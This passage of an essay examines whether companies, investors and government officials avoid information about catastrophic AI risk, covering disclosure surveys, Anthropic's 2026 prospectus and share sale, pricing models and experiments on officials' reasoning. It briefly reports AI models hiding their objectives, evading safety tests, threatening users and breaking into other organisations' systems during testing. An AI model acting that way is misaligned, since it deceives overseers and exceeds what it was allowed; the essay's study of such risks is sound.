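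To judge which risks deserved a mention, the researchers used a survey they had run in late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. After three rounds, the experts considered five risks the most severe for the period to 2030. Few large companies mentioned most of them:

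| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---:|
| **The experts' five most severe** | |
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |
| False information | 16% |
| **For comparison** | |
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Misalignment | 2% |

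Across all the risks, severity had no clear relationship with how many companies acknowledged a risk (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies were somewhat more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their industry was vulnerable to it, but no more likely if experts thought the companies were responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues think this fits a pattern in other kinds of corporate reporting, where companies describe threats to their own finances and neglect harm to the public.

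The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no new precautions, and they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each. The risks overlap, so we can't combine those 18 probabilities as if they were independent. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The survey also counted $100 billion of financial damage as catastrophic, which is less than a tenth of what Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

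A company's silence is weak evidence that its leaders do not know about a risk. Suppose half of all companies have studied misalignment, and 80% of those keep quiet about it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage. Every company that has not studied it also keeps quiet. A company's silence then lowers the probability that it has studied misalignment only from 50% to about 44%. An acknowledgement can also mislead, since a company can mention a risk and do nothing about it.

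The sample also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not publicly traded at the time. It included Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, but we can learn little from the study about what most frontier labs disclose.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has since given investors a much longer list of risks. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

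Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out the most unusual passages in the filing. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. It describes how increasingly autonomous models might cause large-scale harm with no human involved. It also warns that a catastrophe might do more damage than any single insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

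Anthropic also discloses that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline". An investor who takes this seriously should give less weight to Anthropic's future reassurances.

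Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in prospectuses. A company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue for hiding it, so lawyers have reason to include anything that might go wrong. The warnings may therefore reveal little about what Anthropic's leaders privately believe, but they are much better evidence of what its investors could have known. The prospectus was public and free for more than three weeks before the shares began trading, although 93 pages take several hours to read.

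### The share sale

The sale exceeded Anthropic's plans despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83, for a total of $81.34 billion, according to final prospectus figures in Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* also gives a total of $81.3 billion, well above the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in June.

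Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99 that day. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Some reports valued it at more than $2 trillion at the day's peak, but most of the difference comes from counting options and other promised shares.

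Within days the price fell below $83, according to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026). Neither the early jump nor the later fall is good evidence of how investors judged the risk of extinction. They had been able to read the same warnings since October, and the wider US market was at a seven-month low on the day of the debut.

The buyers also had different reasons for investing and different amounts of information. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. In a separate deal, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares, with Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA taking about $10 billion each. Google also had another reason to want Anthropic to do well, because Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121 billion on Google's computing services by 2033. An ordinary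 saver and a supplier investing $10 billion may both ignore the passage on extinction, but probably for different reasons.

### What investors said about extinction

In September, after Anthropic employees spoke publicly about the danger from AI, journalists asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" (Peck 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). He said that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings."

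Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were concentrating on revenue. He even saw a benefit in the warnings, reasoning that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more AI to defend themselves. This argument works for cyberattacks, because customers can survive an attack and pay for better protection, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills the customers.

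Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. But Malek worried far less about the end of humanity than about an operational or security failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map", and that some people feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic.

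These people had plainly heard of the risk, so they do not fit the simplest picture of avoidance. Sarma's remark about meetings is more interesting, because analysts who meet a company's managers can ask them almost anything. They don't ask about extinction, perhaps because they dread the answer, think the chance is tiny or see no way to use the information. Some investment research does mention the subject. In Lauricella's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview for investors before the sale, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes discusses the risk of AI models going rogue. A handful of interviews can't show how common each attitude is.

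### Why an informed investor might still buy

An investor who believes the warnings may still have no financial reason to avoid AI shares. Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and investors discount future money at 5% a year, so the share is worth $100. If everyone then learns that there is a 1% chance of human extinction each year, its value should fall to about $82.50, because people may not be alive to receive the later payments. A supermarket or railway share with the same payments would fall by the same amount. Investors would therefore have a reason to save less and spend more now, but no reason to replace their AI shares with shares in other companies.

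Peck calls existential risk "hard to hedge". An investor could bet against the lab by selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. That bet could make money from an ordinary scandal, but the investor would not be alive to collect after extinction. Insurance would not help either, because neither the insurer nor the customer would be there to settle the claim.

Selling would also do little to make the world safer, because a small investor's shares would go to someone else and the public has limited say over how Anthropic behaves. According to Bercea, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects directors who make up a majority of the board. On the standard economic account, evidence about extinction therefore has no value to such an investor.

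For disasters that people survive, most of the harm may fall on people who own no shares in the company responsible. If Anthropic had a 1% chance of causing an accident that did $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $100 billion. Its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. At a total value of $1.3 trillion, their expected loss would be at most $13 billion, and at least $87 billion would fall on victims, insurers and governments. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company would bear more of the damage through its other holdings, so it has a stronger financial reason to ask Anthropic about accidents than an investor who owns only Anthropic shares.

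Someone who counted the harm to everybody would choose very differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. They find the planner would pay a lot even if the chance were low. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do every job better than people. The planner might instead prefer to develop it if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives, because a small chance of enormous wealth could then outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

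Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in making AI safe. Self-interest could cause that shortfall even if nobody avoided the evidence, because a shareholder receives much of the profit and bears little of the harm.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some people may buy AI shares because they fear what AI will do to them. A translator who expects to lose work to AI could buy shares in the companies that would benefit. If the fear comes true, the shares would replace some of the lost income.

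Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, turns this idea into a model of share prices. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and designed the tests, and AI agents produced the mathematics and most of the text. The model works as follows:

1. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI productivity. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less.
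2. An extra dollar matters more to a poorer household. With the level of risk aversion Chen assumes, it becomes worth (1/0.75)⁴, or about three times as much.
3. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level after the leap, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs the money.
4. Households bid up the price of AI shares today to get this protection.

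Chen also includes a chance that the leap kills everyone. The table gives the price of shares for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.1% | 20% | $10.20 | $9.70 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 0.5% | 20% | $13.80 | $10.60 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
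| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

AI share prices can therefore be high even when many expect AI to make most people poorer. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. At 0.1%, they pay almost the same for both.

The extinction rows also qualify the supermarket example. With a 1% chance of a leap, raising the chance that it kills everyone from zero to 20% lowers the price of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by only 10%. AI shares lose more because extinction removes the outcomes in which they would have paid most. So an investor who buys AI shares as insurance should care somewhat about extinction, since ignoring it means paying too much for them.

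In the model, hedging could raise prices, but there is little evidence that it has. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain part of that. The result also depends on ordinary people not being able to invest in private AI companies. Anthropic's share sale opened one of the largest of these companies to the public, which should make the insurance better and the premium for it smaller. Chen acknowledges several errors in the preface, including a flawed proof about when households would want to block AI development, but the prices in the table do not rely on that proof.

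None of the investors Peck quoted gave hedging as a reason to buy. A better test would compare how people in different jobs invest their savings. If hedging matters, translators and programmers should hold more AI shares than plumbers with similar incomes and knowledge of technology. Programmers may also buy AI shares because they like the products, so researchers would need to ask them how they expect their pay to change.

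### Do share prices reflect AI risk?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for signs of concern in share returns. Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand a different average return on shares that are more exposed to it. Shen's test had four steps:

1. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained words about both AI and risk.
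2. Software sorted these articles into recurring topics, which Shen matched to seven categories of AI risk. Only four of the categories matched any topic, and for each of those four Shen built a daily measure of how much news there was.
3. For each US share, Shen estimated how strongly its price moved with unexpected changes in the news over the previous three, six or twelve months.
4. Shen then checked whether the shares that moved most with each kind of news earned higher returns the next month.

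Only one of the four categories, misinformation, had a reliable effect. In the main version of the test, the shares most sensitive to news about misinformation earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6% to 7% a year, after adjustment for well-known influences on returns. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.43% a month, which could easily be due to chance. Shen also found the effect in all 30 versions of a second method, including those that compared companies in the same industries.

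The label is misleading, however, because the measure came from a single topic about politics and regulation and peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen therefore thinks it tracks how clear the rules for AI are. Investors may be demanding extra return because of uncertainty about policy rather than fear of AI-generated falsehoods, let alone extinction.

The category closest to catastrophic risk covered AI safety and system failures. None of the topics matched it closely enough to produce a daily measure, so Shen could not test it. We therefore do not know from this work whether investors price the risk of losing control of AI.

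Even with a better measure, a study that found no effect might not show that investors are ignoring the risk. The method compares shares with one another, so it would miss any part of the danger that threatened all companies equally. Investors might have understood that no share would protect them from it.

Shen's count of articles is relevant to whether investors could have known. The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned both AI and risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.7% in 2025, or about one in thirteen. A regular reader could hardly have missed that AI carries risks of some kind.

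### How to detect avoidance among investors

Prices and purchases don't show whether investors never read about the risks or read about them and bought anyway. Stockbrokers' apps could show this by recording whether customers open a prospectus and how long they spend on each part, much as savings websites recorded the logins that revealed the ostrich effect. Most customers would probably skip all 93 pages of risks, but that could be because prospectuses are long. Avoidance would be a more likely explanation if customers read about competition and computing costs but left as soon as they reached the passage on catastrophe, especially if they then returned to the financial pages.

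Even that pattern has an innocent explanation, because competition affects which shares to buy and extinction may not. A broker could deal with this by offering customers two free, one-page summaries of equal length. One would describe AI accidents that could badly damage a single lab's share price, and the other would describe extinction. The choices would help to separate three kinds of investor:

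- An investor who only wants useful information should read about the accidents and may skip extinction.
- An investor who dreads bad news should be reluctant to read either, and more reluctant after buying the shares.
- A fund manager who fears being blamed later should avoid the summaries if the broker keeps a record of who opened them, but read them if it does not.

The broker should ask investors for a yes or no, because asking for one greatly reduced avoidance in the laboratory games. A rule requiring companies to report a standard list of AI risks would give investors more to read, but it would not show which investors were choosing not to read it.

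The questions professional investors ask are better evidence of what they want to know than the pages they open. Researchers could count how often analysts ask Anthropic about safety tests when it presents its results, and compare this with how often they ask about other unlikely but expensive events, such as losing a major supplier. If analysts asked about the supplier but never about a serious AI accident of similar likelihood and cost to the company, it would be hard to argue that they ignored the accident because the information was useless to them. Researchers would also need to consider private meetings, because analysts may save their best questions for them.

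Motivated discounting needs a different test, closer to the lawsuit experiment. Researchers could randomly give some people shares in an AI lab and others shares of equal value in an unrelated company, then show everyone the same safety report. If the lab's shareholders found the report more reassuring than the other group did, ownership would have changed how they read it. Including professional analysts would be especially useful, because a habit of dismissing bad news could affect the advice they give to thousands of people.

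## Government officials: experiments and the public record

A government can order a company to disclose what it knows about a danger, while investors can only ask. Researchers know more about how officials handle evidence than about how lab leaders do, because thousands of politicians and civil servants have taken part in experiments. The experiments were about schools, wages and taxes rather than AI, but the participants make or prepare public decisions.

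### Reading figures that point the wrong way

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on 954 Danish local councillors, 39% of the total. The councillors saw invented figures for two suppliers of a public service and had to pick the better one. For example, one school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and another had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but a hasty reader might choose the first because it had more satisfied parents.

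When suppliers had neutral labels such as "School A", about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Among councillors who learned which supplier was public and which was private, between 84% and 98% were right when the answer suited their views on privatisation, but only 38% to 61% were right when it contradicted them most strongly. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias.

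In another experiment, more evidence did not bring supporters of public and private provision closer together. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all showing the same supplier doing better. When that was the private supplier, the estimates imply that going from one set to five raised correct answers from about 77% to 92% among the strongest supporters of private provision and lowered them from about 50% to 42% among the strongest supporters of public provision. The fall might be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups clearly widened. When the public supplier did better, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

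A longer safety report might therefore mainly persuade officials who already agree with it. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* also reports that politicians are more resistant than the public to attempts to correct this bias. But the councillors knew that the figures were invented and gained nothing from answering correctly, so some may have relied on their general opinion instead of working through the figures. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, an article about their own study, Dahlmann and Petersen still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes if it keeps coming for long enough.

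Civil servants are supposed to be more neutral. For *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri gave a similar puzzle to staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. At least part of the survey was answered by 2,878 staff. When the figures described a skin cream, 65% of staff interpreted them correctly. When the same figures described the effect of a minimum wage on poor people's incomes, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

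Some of that difference may arise because the wage question was harder to follow, so comparing people who read the same question measures political bias better. Staff with extreme views on inequality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to answer the wage question correctly when the figures contradicted those views. This bias is much smaller than the one among Danish councillors.

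The wording of a choice had a larger effect. Staff chose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the gamble when the options were worded as people saved, but 65% did when they were worded as deaths. A minister's decision about a dangerous AI system could similarly depend on whether an adviser describes a 90% chance of safety or a 10% chance of disaster.

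Banuri and colleagues also had 81 of the department's economists answer alone and then in pairs. Accuracy on the wage question rose by 12%, though practice may explain the improvement. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording.

### Good news, bad news and the price of a study

In these puzzles, officials misread figures that contradicted their politics, but a lab leader or minister might instead discount news because it is bad. Vivalt and Coville tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) on 400 people at or connected with two development banks. About 21% were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each participant gave probabilities for how much a school programme would raise enrolment, then saw invented results that were randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected.

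Vivalt and Coville measured the weight people gave the new results, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means adopting them completely. In one analysis, people gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. In a stricter analysis, which left out people whose answers moved in the wrong direction or too far, the difference was about 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

People also paid too little attention to how precise each result was. Vivalt and Coville calculate that, after six studies, a reader with both biases would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. That error of about 9% would rarely change a decision. But the biased reader would also be too certain, with a range of likely effects 31% narrower than it should be. Policymakers were not significantly more biased than the other groups, but they started out more optimistic and more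 certain despite knowing less about the programmes.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian municipal officials would pay for evidence. The researchers gave 764 officials, mostly mayors, tickets for a lottery with a trip to the United States as the prize. The officials could exchange some tickets for the result of a study on early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After learning the results, about three quarters changed their estimates, with little sign that they favoured good news.

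Hjort and colleagues then studied 1,818 mayors at a convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and 38% of those invited came. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised a municipality's likelihood of doing so by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not come, only about four extra municipalities sent letters for every 100 invitations. Attending also meant giving up time with other politicians, so the absent mayors were not necessarily avoiding information.

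The Brazilian mayors had an easier task than the Danish councillors, because reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, while Danish parties have argued about privatisation for years. Officials therefore seem more willing to use evidence when acting on it requires little sacrifice and they have not already taken a side. Acting on a warning about catastrophic AI risk may mean giving up economic growth or a lead over China, so the Brazilian result is a poor guide to how officials would respond. None of these experiments offered officials free news that something they were responsible for might kill people, so they cannot show how common dread of such news is in government.

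### What voters reward

An official can also read a warning, believe it and do nothing because the precaution would win no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Each doubling of relief spending after a disaster won the president's party a fraction of a percentage point of the vote. Spending on preparation won no votes that they could detect.

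Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an extra dollar might do less good if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparation. Even a president who knew this would have had little electoral reason to prepare.

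Voters may value preparation more than these election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would put relief first. Majorities favoured prevention even among people who distrusted the government. People may not hear about a flood barrier that works, whereas relief arrives while the disaster is in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. Even officials who are well informed about a danger may therefore misjudge what voters want done about it.

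Officials could neglect a known risk without avoiding information about it, either because voters don't value prevention or because voters value it but rarely hear about it. Publicity could help if voters rarely hear about prevention, but if they don't value it, officials need some other reason to fund it.

The comparison with AI works best for accidents that most people would survive. After a large AI cyberattack, a president could compensate the victims and take credit for it. If humanity lost control of AI, a president might be unable to provide relief or win an election afterward. A self-interested president would therefore have a strong reason to prevent that outcome, but only if they thought it might happen soon.

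### Summits and institutes since 2023

Governments cannot claim they were never told about catastrophic AI risk. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, countries including the United States and China signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments also commissioned a regular scientific report on the dangers.

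The word "safety" then disappeared from the names of the summits. After a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity instead.

The UK and the United States also renamed the AI safety institutes they had set up to study and test models. In February 2025, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias. That month, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) noted that the US institute might close, after Donald Trump had revoked the previous government's order on AI. It stayed open, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for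 AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test models. In September 2025, for example, the US centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses.

A government that did not want to know about dangerous models would be more likely to stop testing them than to rename the institute that runs the tests. The UK's change mostly reduced what its institute would learn about present-day harms such as discrimination. That is more consistent with Kayser-Bril's complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms than with avoidance of catastrophic risk. A new name can still affect which results staff think ministers want to hear. Comparing the institutes' full lists of tests before and after the change would show whether they had quietly dropped any tests for loss of control.

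In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

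The essay matters to American officials who say that China would never agree to a slowdown, though it does not show that China's leaders would slow their own labs. The Party may have other reasons to publish it, such as wanting more influence over international rules. But officials apply unequal standards of proof if they dismiss the essay as propaganda and accept every report of Chinese ambition without checking it. The fair response would be to test the offer, for instance by proposing a small agreement that both sides could verify.

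### What officials could see in 2026

Many officials who know about the general danger have little specific information about it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park, drawing on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, while the technology improves quickly. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test or exploit its loopholes. A government could therefore read every available result and still miss a dangerous capability.

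Officials also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause, so officials had no explanation from the company to learn from.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would give governments more information, such as registering models, assessing their risks independently and reporting incidents. In February 2025, the UK had adopted only one of them, a testing institute. The United States also had an institute and had proposed partial versions of two other measures. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. Some governments have since passed further laws.

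A legislature that knows it could require incident reports and decides not to comes closer to avoiding information than one that has never considered the idea, but it may object to what reporting would cost companies. A better test would be whether lawmakers accept a lab's offer of a free, confidential briefing that creates no new legal duties. Lawmakers who want to learn about the danger should accept, unless they are too busy or expect a sales pitch.

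By September 2026, officials in Washington had plenty of free information about AI models breaking into other organisations' systems. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes several incidents that companies disclosed that summer. Days after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, which is a reasonable argument for treating the incidents as less alarming.

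Members of Congress and the White House could therefore judge Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown against recent events as well as forecasts. Their position on the slowdown is weak evidence of whether they had faced the danger. A president might read every incident report and still oppose a slowdown out of concern about China, and a senator might support one after reading only headlines.

We could learn more from what information officials request. Congress can subpoena company records and witnesses, and New York's city council subpoenaed witnesses in October. Officials could ask how long each break-in went unnoticed, which safeguards staff had switched off and what other incidents the companies had not published. An official who publicly called the risks exaggerated but turned down the answers might well be avoiding information. One who asked for the answers and still opposed a slowdown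 would probably have another reason, such as honest disagreement or the race with China.

### When more evidence is a reason to wait

Some officials reject new rules, saying the evidence is too weak. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and argued that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had also opposed the bill, citing a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

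Casper and colleagues argue that setting the standard of proof too high can prevent the evidence from appearing. Governments that wait for proof before requiring companies to disclose anything may not get that proof, because companies fund much AI research and can keep unfavourable findings private. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record to study.

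Like Kayser-Bril, Casper and colleagues see a parallel with the tobacco industry's calls for more research, and they add the fossil fuel industry's. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but honest scientists ask for more research too. Casper and colleagues also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their industry ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

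The case for waiting is that governments that act too early may, as Bengio and colleagues warn, entrench measures that do not work. For example, a law might require every model to pass a particular safety test, and later models might learn to recognise it. Companies would then pay for a test that gave false reassurance, and officials might think they had solved the problem.

An example with invented figures shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of AI system will do $200 billion of damage, which a rule costing $30 billion would prevent. Acting now prevents $20 billion of damage on average, a net loss of $10 billion. Now suppose that conclusive evidence will arrive after a quarter of the damage has happened, and the government waits for it. If the danger is real, the government spends $30 billion to prevent the remaining $150 billion of damage,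 a net gain of $120 billion. If it isn't, the government spends nothing. Because there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting gains $12 billion on average.

If the possible damage is $2 trillion, acting now gains $170 billion on average, compared with $147 billion for waiting. Waiting gains nothing if the evidence never arrives or arrives only with the catastrophe. In the first example, a $2 billion reporting rule that produced the evidence in time would be well worth having, even though the $30 billion rule would not be worth having yet.

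Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, such as requirements to document risks. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

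Critics of process rules object to the paperwork and fear that the information collected will lead to stricter laws. The paperwork is a real burden, especially for small companies, although Casper and colleagues point out that major labs have already promised to do much of it. The fear of stricter laws is a weaker objection if the information is accurate, because opposing its collection on the grounds that it might persuade the public means choosing strategic ignorance for the public.

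Officials who sincerely want more evidence should therefore support ways of producing it and say what findings would change their minds. Newsom did the first of these in September 2025, a year after his veto, when he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

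## Rules that make risk information reach decision makers

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Governments can also punish people for choosing ignorance, make boards ask about danger, protect employees who speak up, or send in outside testers. Which rule helps depends on why the information is missing. A confidential hotline is useful when staff know about a danger and are afraid to report it, but not when the company never tested for the danger.

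### Publishing figures in the annual report

Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule did not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' industrial sites with those of listed companies from other European countries. After the rule took effect, the UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so the companies were not just selling less.

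The rule probably did not work mainly by revealing new information, because the EU's carbon trading scheme already required companies to measure the emissions of each of these sites and submit them to a public register. The new rule made them add up the figures and print the total where investors would see it. Downar and colleagues suggest that public pressure drove the cuts. They also cite research on US mines, which became safer after companies had to include already public accident records in their annual reports.

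Disclosure may therefore work best on leaders who know about a harm but neglect it because other people suffer it. There is weaker evidence that it works on leaders who have never looked for the harm. Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, describes a "discovery channel", in which managers notice savings they had missed when they prepare a report. Some companies had not measured their emissions until the rule required it, but Witney found no proof that discovery caused the cuts in emissions. He considers even the link between the rule and the cuts only suggestive. One unpublished study found a fall of 16%, while another found only limited evidence of substantial cuts.

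The cuts were largely in the emissions that companies had to report, which came from their own operations and the energy they bought. Researchers have no evidence that the rule reduced emissions by suppliers and customers, which are larger for most companies. A lab that had to publish one set of safety scores might similarly improve those scores and neglect other dangers. Labs would also be harder to compare than emitters. Companies can all report emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed unit for the AI risks that experts consider most severe, and few large companies mention those risks.

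### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose test results can stop a company from testing, because a company that doesn't test has no results to disclose. This can happen even if the company would have tested and disclosed the results voluntarily.

Suppose a company's product has a 90% chance of being safe. Buyers would pay 100 for a product they knew was safe, nothing for one they knew was dangerous, and 90 for one that nobody had tested. A perfect test costs the company 1, and buyers cannot see whether it has run one.

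First suppose the company may hide its results. If buyers paid 90 for a product with no published result, the company could test in secret, sell a safe product for 100 and still get 90 for a dangerous one. After paying for the test, it would earn 98 on average, compared with 90 without testing. But buyers can work this out. They conclude that a company that publishes no result has found its product dangerous, so they refuse to buy. The company now has to test and publish to sell anything, and it earns 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 on average.

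Now suppose the law requires the company to publish any result it has. Hiding a result would be illegal, so if the company publishes nothing, buyers can believe it has not tested, and they go back to paying 90.

| Rule | Average earnings if the company tests | Earnings if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company may hide results | 89 | 0 |
| The company must publish any result | 89 | 90 |

The company therefore stops testing, and nobody knows which one in ten products is dangerous. If the law requires both testing and disclosure, the company still earns 89 and buyers learn which products are dangerous, so a duty to disclose has to come with a duty to test.

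The result under voluntary disclosure depends on buyers being suspicious when a company reports no test results. A lab's customers may not be, since most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, and then the lab might test too little under either rule. But labs also have reasons to test that the example leaves out, such as finding a flaw while it is cheap to repair. A disclosure rule is most likely to discourage tests that have little commercial use and could bring very bad publicity, as many tests for catastrophic risk do.

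A duty to test can also fail if the company picks the test. As in the stop-rule example, a leader who must run a test and fears the result will prefer one that misses most dangerous systems. The rule has to set a minimum standard for the test or have someone other than the company choose it.

### When ignorance counts as knowledge

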